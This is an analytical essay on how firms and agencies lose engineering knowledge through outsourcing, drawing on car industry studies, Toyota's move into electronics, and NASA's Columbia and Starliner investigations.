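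Volkswagen set up a software company, later called Cariad, in 2020, and software problems delayed the electric Porsche Macan and Audi Q6 e-tron. In 2024 Volkswagen agreed to a deal worth up to $5.8 billion with Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, which included a joint venture to develop software and electronics. Part of the money bought Rivian shares, so the sum overstates what Volkswagen paid for knowledge. Cariad also had to meet conflicting demands from several brands, which may explain the delays just as well as inexperience does.

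### Wider tests

The mirroring hypothesis is the idea that firms divide their work the way engineers divide the product. If it held everywhere, a modular product would come from separate firms that exchange little information. Most of the industry and company studies that Colfer and Baldwin reviewed support it, but many groups of volunteers who develop software together do not follow the pattern. Colfer and Baldwin favoured firms with broader knowledge in fast-changing industries, and described such firms as partly mirroring the product. They compared organizations, though, so a firm that follows the pattern and does well may not be doing well because of it.

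Glenn Hoetker tested the idea on laptop displays in *Do Modular Products Lead to Modular Organizations?* and found only partial support for it. More modular designs made it easier for companies to change partners, but companies were slower to move the work outside. In another study of laptop displays, which Wolter and Veloso cite in *The Effects of Innovation on Vertical Structure*, he found that computer makers tended to produce innovative displays themselves when the technology was very uncertain.

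Laptops also became less modular in some ways. Weinstein argued in *Power Management as a System-Level Inhibitor of Modularity* (2004) that the need to save power was pushing mobile computers towards more integral designs. The processor, display, disk and software all draw on the same battery, so specifying each part separately can't ensure that the battery lasts. Desktop computers don't have this problem because they plug into the wall.

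Furlan, Cabigiosu and Camuffo studied makers of air conditioning equipment and their suppliers. They found that a modular component reduced the need for the two sides to exchange information when its technology was stable, but not when it was changing. Takeishi found a similar result in an industry with very different products. The air conditioning study measured how closely firms worked together, so it doesn't directly show that a buyer needs knowledge of its own. Leo's *Breaking Mirror for the Customers* describes growing evidence against the simple form of the mirroring hypothesis.

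### Four conditions

A buyer that knows nothing about the inside of a part still has to specify it, check it and get mistakes corrected. It can do this safely if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What it allows the buyer to do | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The interface holds | Specify the part by how it connects | Magneto-resistive heads |
| Tests reveal the faults | Check the part when it arrives | Gearboxes whose bearings seized in service |
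| Several suppliers can replace one another | Correct a mistake by buying elsewhere | Resists, once a chip process depends on them |
| The technology is stable | Rely on the same arrangement for the next product | Car software |

A component's technology does not always have to be stable for a firm to drop knowledge of it safely. Disk drives improved very quickly, but computer assemblers' ignorance of them did little harm because the improvements stayed inside the drive. Wolter and Veloso call an innovation autonomous if it requires no changes elsewhere in the product and systemic if it does. A buyer can ignore rapid autonomous change, but even slow systemic change will eventually cause it problems. This rule is not fully reliable, because buyers of memory chips lagged even when the links between components stayed the same.

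A firm may have several possible suppliers and still find it hard to switch between them. A chip maker can choose among resist makers at the start, but it spends many months fitting one resist into its process, and changing it later is extremely costly. Kapoor and Adner also report that firms without their own mask production usually work with a single mask supplier while developing a generation and add others once the technology has matured. A buyer may therefore have the least choice of supplier during development, when it most needs help.

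A real choice of suppliers gives a firm some protection even if the technology is uncertain. In a study that Wolter and Veloso cite, greater technological uncertainty made car companies more likely to buy a component if many suppliers offered it, but had no clear effect if few did. Those companies may have been wrong, however. BMW's experience is more direct evidence. In June 2024 it dropped an order worth about 2 billion euros with Northvolt, which had fallen behind on deliveries, and it still had other cell makers to buy from. But BMW understood cells well, so we can't tell from this case how easily a buyer without that knowledge would have switched.

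A buyer needs all four conditions because each guards against a different problem. The gearboxes used mature technology and had a well-understood interface, but no test at delivery revealed the fault. The disk drives in personal computers met all four conditions, so the personal computer is a good example for the interface view but a poor guide to other products.

Suppose each of the four conditions has a 90 percent chance of lasting five years. If they fail independently, the chance that all four last is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. A firm that drops its knowledge of 20 such parts should then expect at least one condition to fail for about seven of them. If the conditions always fail together, the number falls to two. The 90 percent figure is invented, but a firm that buys hundreds of parts will almost certainly be wrong about some of them.

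### Noticing that a condition has lapsed

A firm that no longer understands a component can still test its interface specification by occasionally fitting another supplier's part and changing nothing else. If the product then works badly, the specification no longer covers everything that matters. The test also shows whether the firm could switch suppliers. It requires a second supplier and engineers who know how the whole product should behave, but nobody who could design the part.

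The buyer can also count the cases in which every part passes its own test but the product still fails. A rising count suggests that the parts are affecting one another in ways the specifications leave out. Repeated redesign is a similar sign, and it was common at Fiat. Each delay can be blamed on something specific to that project, so someone has to compare projects over several years to see the pattern.

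Suppliers' patents may give an earlier warning. If Lee and Veloso's result holds for other products, suppliers will patent more inventions about how their parts work with other parts when the technology becomes uncertain. A buyer could look for this each year by sorting the abstracts of suppliers' patents into those about the part itself and those about its links to other parts, much as the head of engine controls at one of the aero-engine makers did for Prencipe. Patents take time to appear, though, and the buyer needs someone who can tell the two kinds apart.

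Bouamama and Shibata (2017), in *Quantifying the emergence of modularity trap Case of Hard Disc Drive industry*, used a more formal measure, a coupling index that rates how strongly a product's components depend on one another, to detect the modularity trap in disk drives. A firm could recalculate such an index for each new model, but its engineers can count only the dependencies they know about. If they understand only the interfaces, they will probably miss the dependencies that matter most.

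Some signs that a firm should have kept its knowledge appear late. Sharon Novak and Scott Stern studied luxury cars and found that outsourced systems tended to start out better, while systems made in-house improved more over the life of the model. A firm that judges its suppliers at launch will see the benefits of outsourcing first. *Nuanced case for outsourcing by automakers* (2008) advised carmakers to weigh the flexibility and savings of outsourcing against these later effects. In a reader's comment on the article in MIT Sloan Management Review, Bill Young, who runs workshops on using suppliers, described an energy distributor that had outsourced its engineering. It noticed the problem only because it was spending so much, and then realized it no longer understood cables and transformers well enough to plan its investments.

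Fitting another supplier's gearbox would not have revealed the hidden weakness that grounded aircraft in 1997, since the replacement would have worked on the day of the test. But Companies A and C knew they were asking for a gearbox for a much more powerful engine than before. When a buyer plans to make its product larger, hotter or faster, or expects customers to use it in a new way, it can ask whether the part's good record still applies, and pay an independent expert to answer if nobody inside the firm can.

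A warning helps only if the firm has time to act on it. Fiat began to consider reversing its outsourcing around 2000 but did not find a solution until 2005. One of its managers told Zirpoli and Becker that the company should have brought the lost skills back in-house but had "no money and no time".

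## NASA and its contractors: what happens when a buyer loses expertise

NASA learned how much it had forgotten when problems arose on two spacecraft carrying people, whereas Fiat had learned this from late cars and rising costs. Both times, NASA published an investigation of what it had and hadn't understood about the work it had bought. The findings are more detailed than anything a carmaker has released, but NASA is an unusual buyer. It orders a few spacecraft at a time, often has only one or two possible suppliers, and can rarely test a part as often as a car company can.

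### Smart buyers and intelligent customers

The political scientist Donald Kettl studied government contracting in *Sharing Power* (1993) through cases ranging from telephone service to toxic waste and nuclear weapons plants. He argued that to be a smart buyer, an agency has to know what to buy, whom to buy it from, and what it has bought.

Kettl starts from the usual case for contracting, which assumes that several sellers compete and the buyer can recognize a good product. But government often buys things that only one or two firms can supply. The agency then can't rely much on competition and has to judge more for itself, so it needs staff who know the subject. Yet agencies usually contract out in order to have fewer staff.

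Nuclear regulators have turned a similar idea into a duty. In Britain, the company that holds the licence for a nuclear site stays responsible for safety no matter who does the work. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects it to be an "intelligent customer" that knows what work the site needs, specifies it, supervises the contractor and technically reviews the result. One licence condition also requires the company to have enough money and staff to operate safely, and to control any reorganization that could affect safety. Licensees therefore keep a list of the posts and skills they need, called the nuclear baseline, and assess proposed cuts against it.

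Neither standard requires the buyer to be able to do the work itself. Unlike Kettl's, the British rule requires a written record of who knows what. A nuclear operator has to consider the loss of knowledge when it proposes to remove a post, whereas Takeishi's carmaker noticed only after some years that its engineers were forgetting. However, a list of posts can't show whether the people in them are still competent.

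### Marshall's dirty hands

In 1960 the Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun moved to NASA and became the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama. The Army had designed and built rockets in its own arsenal, but NASA planned to spend about 90 percent of its money in industry. Von Braun wanted to keep roughly a tenth of Marshall's money for work inside the centre, which people there called keeping their hands dirty, so that its engineers could judge what the contractors did.

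For the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, Marshall built three test versions of the first stage and the first two that flew. Boeing built the later ones. Marshall's laboratories also had what von Braun called automatic responsibility. The structures laboratory, for example, was responsible for structures in every rocket the centre managed, including the contractors' stages, and did not wait for a project manager to ask.

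Roger Bilstein's history of the Saturn programme, *Stages to Saturn* (1980), describes how NASA's own expertise helped a contractor. In 1962, pressure waves built up in the combustion chamber of an F-1, the first-stage engine, and destroyed it on a test stand. Neither Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, nor anyone else could explain the waves. Jerry Thomson of NASA's Marshall centre led a joint team that ran about 2,000 full-scale tests over the next few years. They set off small bombs inside the running engine to start the waves, and changed the plate that injects the fuel until the waves died out by themselves. Helping the supplier technically is the sixth of the nine skills on Fine and Whitney's list.

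None of the 13 Saturn Vs broke up in flight. That is weak evidence for the value of having Marshall's own engineers do hands-on work, because the programme also had an enormous budget and Marshall employed more than 7,000 civil servants at its peak. After Apollo, the centre lost about half of them and built much less.

The loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, however, suggests that keeping expertise does little good if the people who have it can't stop a bad decision. Hot gas escaped through a joint in a solid rocket booster that Morton Thiokol had made and Marshall managed. Marshall engineers had criticized the joint's design in memos in the late 1970s, one of which called it completely unacceptable. Their managers accepted it anyway, and later waived a formal constraint on launching so that flights could continue.

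### From oversight to insight

NASA distinguishes two ways of monitoring a contractor's work. Under oversight, its staff review the work directly and approve it. Under insight, they monitor it through the contractor's data and a limited number of checks.

In 1995 a review team under Christopher Kraft, NASA's first flight director, described the shuttle as a mature and reliable system. The team recommended that NASA hand shuttle operations to a single contractor and reduce its own safety and quality staff, whose work it thought duplicated the contractors'. In September 1996 NASA signed a six-year contract worth about $7 billion with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. The contract replaced a dozen older ones, and for most routine work NASA moved from supervising contractors directly ("oversight") to monitoring their performance ("insight").

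The contractor's employees now did most of the inspecting. In the late 1980s, technicians preparing a shuttle had to stop at more than 40,000 points and wait for a government inspector to check the work. By 2003 there were about 8,500 such points. Inspectors also told investigators that managers had discouraged them from making checks that weren't on the list. Such unannounced checks might have deterred a careless contractor.

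The contractor could settle "in-family" problems, which engineers had seen before and understood, while NASA handled "out-of-family" ones. This arrangement saves a lot of work, but someone has to know enough to tell the two apart.

Staff numbers come from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* and reported in August 2003:

| Shuttle programme staff | 1993 | 1996 | 2002 |
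|---|---|---|---|
| NASA civil servants | 3,781 | 2,596 | 1,718 |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 21,029 | 15,744 |
| Contractors' employees per civil servant | 7.0 | 8.1 | 9.2 |

NASA's side of the workforce shrank by 55 percent and the contractors' side by 40 percent. More than half of NASA's reduction came before the new contract took effect in October 1996, so budget cuts were already reducing the agency's own staff. The contract then made it easier to operate without them.

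### *Columbia*

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after *Columbia* lifted off, a piece of insulating foam fell from its external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had come off on at least 65 of the 79 earlier missions for which investigators had usable pictures, although the shuttle's original specification allowed no debris to hit it. Managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

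While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers from NASA, United Space Alliance and Boeing tried to work out how bad the damage was. Boeing's analysts used a program called Crater, which engineers had calibrated on pieces of debris of about 3 cubic inches. They estimated that the foam that hit *Columbia* was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times larger. Boeing was moving the work from California to Texas, and the Texas analysts were doing it for the first time without the more experienced Californian team. Crater predicted that the foam had gone all the way through the protective tiles. The analysts reasoned that the program usually overestimated damage, and concluded that the shuttle could land safely.

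The managers who received the conclusion were in the position of Brusoni's imaginary engineer, who must notice that a program doesn't fit the problem. To do that, they would have had to know what Crater was for, but they saw only a summary of the conclusion on slides. They also relied on a NASA specialist who thought the damage would be minor. He was a specialist in tiles, but the foam had hit the front edge of the wing, which is made of a different material, reinforced carbon.

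The board's members blamed years of staff cuts and outsourcing for removing "layers of experience and hands-on systems knowledge" from the agency. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board, said NASA officials had to make decisions in areas where the agency had contracted out the expertise. The board looked for signs that contractors had taken shortcuts and found none. This fits the point about deterrence, since tougher penalties would not have prevented an honest mistake in using a program.

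Lost expertise was only one of the causes the board named. Managers were under pressure to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money. NASA also still employed people who suspected the wing was damaged. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the damage assessment, wanted satellite pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. The case resembles *Challenger* in that respect, but by 2003 fewer people inside NASA could have backed him up.

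The board also ran a test that NASA could have run earlier. In July 2003 it used a gas gun to fire a piece of foam at a wing panel at about the speed of the real impact, and the foam knocked a hole about 40 centimetres wide. Many people at NASA had thought foam was too light to do this. As with the Navy's titanium, the test wasn't hard to do once somebody thought it was worth doing.

### Starliner's flights

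After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA decided to buy rides to the space station for its astronauts instead of designing a replacement. According to *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, the NASA inspector general's summary of a June 2026 audit, the agency awarded fixed-price contracts in 2014 to Boeing, for $4.2 billion, and to SpaceX, for $2.6 billion. The companies own their spacecraft, and NASA pays for transport. Both companies agreed to be ready by 2017.

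Boeing's capsule, Starliner, had trouble on every flight. NASASpaceflight (2026) gives the history:

- In December 2019, on the first test without a crew, a clock error made the capsule fire its thrusters too much. It entered the wrong orbit, and ten thrusters failed.
- In August 2021, 13 of 24 oxidizer valves stuck shut before launch, and Boeing had to replace the whole service module, the section that holds most of the propulsion system.
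- In May 2022 Starliner reached the station, but three thrusters failed on the way.
- In June 2024 it carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Several thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time the crew could not fully control the capsule.

Wilmore and Williams docked safely after the crew and flight controllers recovered some of the thrusters. NASA later sent Starliner home empty, and one of the crew module's thrusters failed on the way down. The astronauts, who had expected to be away for eight to 14 days, came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

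In February 2025 NASA set up an independent Program Investigation Team, and it released the team's report a year later. NASA then classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because the crew had lost the ability to manoeuvre near the station and the costs were high. According to the auditors, that decision came 21 months after the flight.

Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, explains that the software stopped using five thrusters, which hadn't broken, because their pressure left the allowed range. Heat had turned some of the oxidizer to vapour on its way to the thrusters. The heat also made a soft seal in the valve swell and partly block the flow, because the valve's design and manufacture did not hold the seal firmly enough. The helium leaks came from seals that propellant had degraded over time.

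### What NASA could not see

The investigators traced much of this to NASA's "limited-touch" approach to acquiring and managing the spacecraft, which they said left the agency knowing too little about the system to certify it for human flight. They also found that NASA had applied insight and oversight inconsistently.

In *NASA on Starliner*, Zimmerman, a critic of the investigation's conclusions, quotes its findings that NASA had "insufficient systems knowledge and available data" to accept a vehicle still in development as if it were a finished service, and that early in the programme the agency worked under Space Act Agreements. These are looser than ordinary contracts and do not let NASA impose its requirements. Under them, NASA's teams could not give Boeing feedback during key design phases or insist that Boeing resolve any comments they did submit.

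So the buyer was shut out when its advice would have been cheapest to follow. In spacecraft, as in Brusoni's chemical plants, early design decisions probably settle most of the cost. A reader commenting on Zimmerman's post quotes an example from the report. NASA rightly required the system that brings the capsule out of orbit to keep working after any two failures, but failed to check that Starliner met the requirement. Starliner's propulsion system had lacked this protection since early development, and nobody identified the flaw until shortly before the 2024 flight.

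Engineers also had too little data. According to Briefly's *NASA says Boeing, leadership to blame for Starliner*, the 311-page report lists low data transmission rates and a lack of onboard storage on the earlier flights, as well as inadequate testing of the propulsion system. The shortage of data mattered more for Starliner than it would for a car because the capsule discards its service module before landing and the module burns up, so engineers cannot recover the thrusters and take them apart.

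NASA also had limited insight into data held by Boeing's subcontractors. Aerojet Rocketdyne supplied the service module's thrusters, and NASA had no contract with it for them. Reuters reported in May 2022 that Aerojet blamed a cleaning chemical Boeing had used for the valves sticking in 2021, and that Boeing disputed this. A customer in NASA's position has to decide which of two experts to believe about a part it has never tested itself. Boeing was also a buyer that needed to understand its supplier's valves.

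Missing data don't explain everything. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote to staff that investigators of the earlier flights had often stopped after finding and fixing the direct cause, or had accepted an anomaly as unexplained, and that they had sometimes identified the wrong direct cause. Boeing also let the propulsion system run outside its qualified limits, and NASA approved exceptions and flew it. After the 2019 flight, NASA planned to assess Boeing's workplace culture by interviewing a sample of its managers, engineers and technicians. Those interviews probably couldn't have revealed the valve and thruster faults that came next.

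The inspector general's auditors found a problem that was harder to blame on the contract. NASA had a limited right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator but didn't use it, so it never fully analysed the failures in simulation. The auditors thought NASA was overconfident because Boeing had long experience and was using components that had flown before.

Schedule and programme pressure made matters worse. Isaacman counted more than 30 launch attempts before the 2024 flight, and witnesses told investigators they believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. According to Scientific American, ground staff also raised concerns about data transparency while the astronauts were in orbit.

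NASA's wish for a second supplier contributed to this. It wanted two different spacecraft so that a fault in one would not leave it without transport. This is good practice for a buyer, but Isaacman concluded that the goal had influenced engineering decisions. A second supplier protects a buyer only if the buyer is willing to reject it, and NASA found that hard because rejecting Boeing would have left it with only one supplier.

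The investigators made 61 recommendations on technical faults, organization and culture. The hardware recommendations covered the overheated oxidizer, the swelling seals, the helium leaks and the missing protection for leaving orbit. The investigators also wanted NASA to have more control over development in future contracts. Isaacman promised not to fly another crew on Starliner until Boeing had corrected the causes and fully qualified the propulsion system.

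### Turning back toward oversight

Isaacman said he would shift NASA from insight to oversight and convert contractor posts into civil service ones, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). He was not a neutral judge of Boeing. Reuters reporter Roulette notes that Isaacman had paid for two private flights with SpaceX and had long criticized the older contractors. But he put much of the blame on NASA, and the inspector general's office, which does not answer to him for its findings, reached similar conclusions about the agency's overconfidence.

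The change extended beyond Starliner. SatNews' *NASA Converts Test Expert Ray Williams to Civil Servant* (2026) reported one conversion in July. In August, 180 new civil servants took the oath at the Ames Research Center in California, many of them after years of working on NASA's missions. In a September note to staff, published in Cowing's *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA* (2026), Isaacman said that NASA teams were visiting suppliers and subcontractors to get late valves and actuators, and were building some components themselves when necessary. The subcontractors are the firms whose data NASA couldn't see on Starliner, though pressing a firm for delivery is different from understanding its product.

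On 18 November Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, announced a programme called NASA Builds to restore the agency's ability to make things. He wrote from the Langley Research Center in Virginia, where in 1958 a small government team designed the Mercury capsule and built its early test versions. In Kshatriya's account, which Cowing (2026) published in full in *Amit Kshatriya*, the team later knew how to be "a demanding and capable customer" because they had done the work by hand. The programme adopts as policy the argument for doing over watching that the Government Executive essay made 22 years earlier.

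It is too early to tell whether any of this works. NASA OIG has opened an audit of the plan to move engineering and support work from contractors to civil servants. Almost 4,000 people, about a fifth of NASA's staff, chose to leave in 2025 as part of a government-wide effort to cut jobs. The 180 people who took the oath at Ames would replace fewer than one in 20 of them, although Ames was only one ceremony. The auditors warned in June 2026 that a staff shortage could still hinder oversight and delay Starliner's certification. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) lists their six recommendations, all of which NASA agreed to. They include hiring for critical skills, getting access to companies' simulator tests, and withholding payments to Boeing until it has a certified spacecraft.

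Starliner has not flown since 2024. In November 2025 NASA and Boeing cut the firm order from six missions to four and made the next flight cargo only. They plan to launch it in January 2027 and to carry a crew in mid-2028. Boeing has added thermal barriers and metal parts that carry heat away, and has changed the software so that the thrusters fire in fewer pulses. In ground tests the thrusters ran about 100 degrees Fahrenheit cooler. Boeing is also redesigning the valve, which must pass tests before a crew flies.

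### Why SpaceX's capsule flew

SpaceX won its contract on the same day as Boeing, in the same programme. Its Crew Dragon has carried astronauts since 2020, and the inspector general counted 12 completed crewed missions by June 2026. NASA had paid $17 million to bring some of them forward to cover for Starliner, and in May it moved to add six more missions to SpaceX's contract, according to Spaceflight Now (2026).

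| | Boeing's Starliner | SpaceX's Crew Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the 2014 contract | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Agreed date | 2017 | 2017 |
| Certified to carry crews | Not by the end of 2026 | 2020 |
| Earlier experience with the station | One successful docking without a crew | A cargo capsule in service since 2012 |
| Maker of the capsule's thrusters | Aerojet Rocketdyne | SpaceX |

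Zimmerman argues that freedom can't be what went wrong at Boeing, because SpaceX had the same freedom, and that NASA should stop buying from the worse company instead of supervising everyone more closely. A reader added that NASA's earlier disasters had all happened under closer supervision. *Challenger* supports that point, and so does the comparison between SpaceX and Boeing. They had the same kind of contract and the same customer, but SpaceX did much better with less money.

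The contract therefore can't explain the difference by itself, but it could still explain part of the harm. A buyer that checks nothing will do well with a good supplier and badly with a poor one, so its lack of checking won't show when the supplier is good. Dragon's success could mean that NASA needed no expertise, or that it was lucky in one of its two choices.

SpaceX had a cargo flight break up in 2015, a rocket explode on the pad in 2016, and a Crew Dragon explode on a test stand in April 2019. But before it carried a crew to the station, it had made about 20 cargo flights there, each of which brought back a capsule for engineers to examine. Boeing had nothing comparable for Starliner. SpaceX also makes its own thrusters, so its capsule designers could talk directly to the people who understood the valves. SpaceX's knowledge boundary lay at least as far out as its production boundary,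 while Boeing had to understand a supplier's part and seems not to have understood it well enough.

The supplier probably accounts for most of the difference, but NASA's own knowledge also differed between the two cases. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, acknowledged in July 2020 that NASA had naturally spent more time on SpaceX, which had the newer approach, and perhaps not enough on Boeing, the more traditional company. NASA paid closer attention to SpaceX because it distrusted SpaceX's methods and trusted Boeing.

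Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, described some of NASA's oversight to Spaceflight Now in December 2019. NASA had required safety improvements to the rocket's helium tanks and engines. Its certification requirements had led SpaceX to land the capsule with parachutes instead of thrusters, and a change NASA requested had cut the seats from seven to four. These interventions caused delay, and no one can know how many of them prevented an accident. But they show that a buyer could still examine the work closely under a "limited-touch" contract if it chose to.

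Relying on NASA's knowledge could also lead to mistakes. Shotwell said that the agency, SpaceX and Boeing had all relied on an assumption about parachute loads that dated from Apollo. The assumption was wrong, and she thought the resulting problems had delayed SpaceX by as much as 18 months. Collins also made his marking errors because his knowledge was out of date, by about ten years compared with about 50 for the parachute assumption.

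Choosing the better supplier, as Zimmerman recommends, also takes expertise. This is the second of Kettl's three questions, and NASA got it wrong in 2014, when the official who made the selection judged Boeing's proposal the strongest and worth its higher price. Many people outside the agency would have agreed at the time. NASA could correct the mistake only because it had hired a second company, and it needed ten years and a flight with two people aboard to be sure which company was better.

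Dragon's record is good but short. By the 3/p rule, 13 flawless flights rule out only a failure rate above about one in four, while NASA requires these spacecraft to lose a crew less than once in 270 flights. The rest of NASA's confidence in Dragon has to come from people who have studied the design. NASA will need such people for Starliner too, perhaps more urgently, because SpaceX reportedly plans to retire Dragon by 2030, which could leave NASA dependent on the spacecraft it understands less well.

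## How manufacturers keep component knowledge alive without producing

NASA is now paying to recover knowledge it once had. Carmakers that buy most of their parts face a similar loss. A March 1999 survey by Takeishi and two colleagues suggests how large this loss can be. Japanese suppliers scored how much their main customer knew about a part, from 1 (not very much) to 5 (very much).

| Who designed the part | Responses | Component knowledge | Architectural knowledge |
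|---|---|---|---|
| The carmaker | 16 | 4.24 | 4.22 |
| The supplier, to the carmaker's requirements (black-box) | 128 | 3.61 | 3.89 |
| The supplier alone | 6 | 2.71 | 3.09 |

Carmakers knew less about a part when the supplier did more of the design. Between the first row and the second, component knowledge drops by 0.63 and architectural knowledge by only 0.33, presumably because a carmaker still has to fit every part into its car. The last row averages only six answers, so if one of those suppliers had scored its customer two points higher, the average would have risen by a third of a point.

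The figures alone don't show that handing over the design caused the gap, because carmakers may have handed over the parts they understood least. But the engineer's account of colleagues gradually forgetting what they knew is some evidence that outsourcing was at least partly to blame.

### Careers, reports and classes

Some carmakers lost less component knowledge than others, even when they bought from the same suppliers. Takeishi interviewed eight carmakers and, in the summer of 1997, asked 63 of their engineers how long they had worked on their current component and on components in general. At two companies, few engineers had worked on one component for more than seven to ten years, while two others kept engineers on the same component for much of their careers.

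Moving engineers around builds their architectural knowledge but somewhat weakens their component knowledge. One carmaker's engineers still scored above average on both, and Takeishi attributed this to several policies the company used together.

The company would not promote engineers to manager unless they had worked on different components. It moved them only within a division, so an engineer who had designed one chassis part would move to another chassis part, where much of the old knowledge still applied. Engineers who wanted to stay with one component could take a recently introduced specialist career path with its own promotions.

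Engineers who did move could read design standards and know-how reports that their predecessors had written, and take internal classes on the new component. Other carmakers seldom offered such classes. Managers also judged engineers mainly on their contributions to component technology, and much less on their work for a particular car, partly because a manager can more easily see who improved a brake than who improved a car.

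Rivals didn't copy these policies, even though none of them needs special equipment. Many wanted to rotate their engineers, but the heads of their design departments objected to losing experienced people, and a company has to overrule those objections year after year. Engineers with a deadline also tend to put off writing reports that will only help somebody else later. The policies also depend on one another, because a company that rotates its engineers without good reports and classes may end up with people who know a little about every part but not enough about any of them.

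These methods mostly preserve a buyer's ability to write a specification, evaluate bids and suggest improvements, which are three of the nine skills on Fine and Whitney's list. They mainly take up engineers' time. If an engineer moves to a different component every eight years and works at half speed for the first six months, the company loses three months of work in every 96, or about 3 percent. These figures are invented, but the actual loss is probably modest.

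The evidence is thin, and Takeishi called it anecdotal. It comes from one unnamed carmaker, which may have scored well because it hired better engineers. The carmakers in his study still made about a quarter of the detailed drawings themselves. If a company made none, people who had never designed the part would eventually write its know-how reports.

### Making a tenth and buying the rest

A firm can keep gaining direct experience of a part by making some of what it needs and buying the rest. Researchers call this concurrent or plural sourcing. In *Why do firms both make and buy?*, Parmigiani (2007) surveyed small manufacturers and found evidence that it is a distinct choice, not just a halfway point between making and buying.

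Suppose a supplier charges €100 for a part that would cost the firm €120 to make. If the firm makes 10 percent of its parts and buys the rest, the average cost is 0.1 × 120 + 0.9 × 100 = €102, which is 2 percent more than buying them all. The increase equals the share made in-house times the extra unit cost, so it would be 5 percent if making the part cost 50 percent more than buying it. To recover the 2 percent, the firm has to use what it learns to buy the other 90 percent for about 2.2 percent less, or to avoid failures that would cost as much.

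*How Much to Make and How Much to Buy?* (Puranam, Gulati and Bhattacharya, 2013) models how much of a part a firm should make in-house when it also buys from a supplier. A firm that makes some of a part better understands the supplier's costs and can more credibly threaten to make the rest. Competition from the supplier also disciplines the firm's own factory. In the model, these gains grow with the volume made or bought, and each source may become more expensive as it supplies more.

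A simplified version keeps only the first of these effects. Let x be the share the firm makes, and suppose that making it lowers the supplier's price by a fraction kx. If the bought part costs 1 and the in-house part costs 1.2, the average cost is

1.2x + (1 − x)(1 − kx)

The firm's total cost is lowest when the share it makes itself is x = (k − 0.2) / 2k. If k is 0.25, the firm should make a tenth, which lowers the supplier's price by 2.5 percent and leaves the firm 0.25 percent better off than if it bought everything. If it makes a fifth, the gain disappears, and if k is 0.2 or less, it should make nothing. Nobody knows k for a real part, so the formula can help a firm think about the choice but can't tell it exactly how much to make.

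An engineer probably learns much more from the first thousand parts than from the next hundred thousand, so the assumption that the benefit grows steadily with volume is doubtful for knowledge. If learning does slow this way, the firm should make only enough parts to encounter the problems of real production, as BMW does at its pilot plant.

When a firm makes a tenth of its supply of a part, what it learns also depends on which tenth it makes. The economist Oliver Williamson suspected that firms that seem to make and buy the same thing are really making one thing and buying another. Puranam and colleagues describe a study of American trucking companies that used their own drivers for trips starting and ending at company depots, and outside drivers for other trips of the same length and weight. A manufacturer that makes the easy version of a part and buys the hard one will learn little about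 the hard one.

Drug companies seem to make the better choice about which work to keep in-house. Krzeminska, Hoetker and Mellewigt (2010) report in *A Concurrent Reconceptualization of Concurrent Sourcing* that earlier research found these companies tended to give knowledge-intensive development projects to their own teams and data-intensive ones to contractors. The paper also reports that the firms Parmigiani studied more often both made and bought the same component when the technology was uncertain, which is when the carmakers Takeishi studied gained most from knowing the part. Studies disagree about whether firms make and buy the same component more often when a supplier's performance is hard to judge.

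There is less evidence about whether these practices work than about how firms use them. Tiwana and Kim (2016), in *Concurrent IT Sourcing*, surveyed 233 firms and found that doing some computing work in-house while outsourcing the same kind of work improved both, but only when the vendor's capabilities complemented the client's. A firm that only duplicates its vendor's skills may therefore gain little. Because this finding comes from a survey about computing services, it is only weak evidence that the practice works for car parts.

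Making part of the supply can also damage relations with suppliers, who may see it as a threat to take away their business. Porcher (2019), in *Concurrent Sourcing in Local Public Services*, raises this risk and notes that few researchers have tested how the approach affects performance. Even so, the share of services that American local governments both provided themselves and contracted out rose from 18 percent in 1992 to 24 percent in 2002.

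Making some of a component in-house keeps all nine of the buyer's skills in practice for the version the firm makes. No other method does this, but it needs a production line and a trained workforce, so few firms could afford it for more than a handful of parts.

### How Toyota learned electronics

Toyota had to acquire knowledge of electronics that it had never had. It had spun off Denso in 1949 and bought several important electrical and electronic parts only from Denso, although its rule was to have two suppliers for every part. By 1985 almost half of the engines in its cars had electronic fuel injection. According to Toyota's *In-House Production of Electronic Components and Semiconductors at Hirose Plant*, people at the company feared they would no longer understand how such parts worked inside, and in 1984 it decided to develop some itself.

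Twice a year Toyota set each supplier a target for cutting prices, based on a detailed estimate of the supplier's costs and technology. This worked for mechanical parts, whose basic technology Toyota's engineers knew. Ahmadjian and Lincoln (2000), in *Keiretsu, Governance, and Learning*, found that Toyota was less able to judge Denso's prices for electronics and worried that Denso was holding back information about its costs. When Toyota was planning its new electronics plant in 1987, one of its managers looked forward to pushing Denso harder on price.

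Toyota started by producing the control unit for power steering in November 1985 and went on to units for suspensions. It had no experience with semiconductors, so in 1987 it signed an agreement with Toshiba, which helped it build a chip factory and trained its staff. Denso trained some of them too. The factory, at Hirose in Toyota City, was complete by March 1989. Toyota also hired electrical engineers in mid-career, which was unusual in Japan, and by the late 1990s they made up 10 percent of its engineers and 30 percent of its new engineering recruits.

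Toyota already held about a quarter of Denso's shares and could have bought control, but Ahmadjian and Lincoln's interviewees thought only learning by doing would spread component knowledge through Toyota's own organization. Some also valued Denso's work for other carmakers because it gave Denso a wider view of the industry. They expected those customers to leave if Toyota took over.

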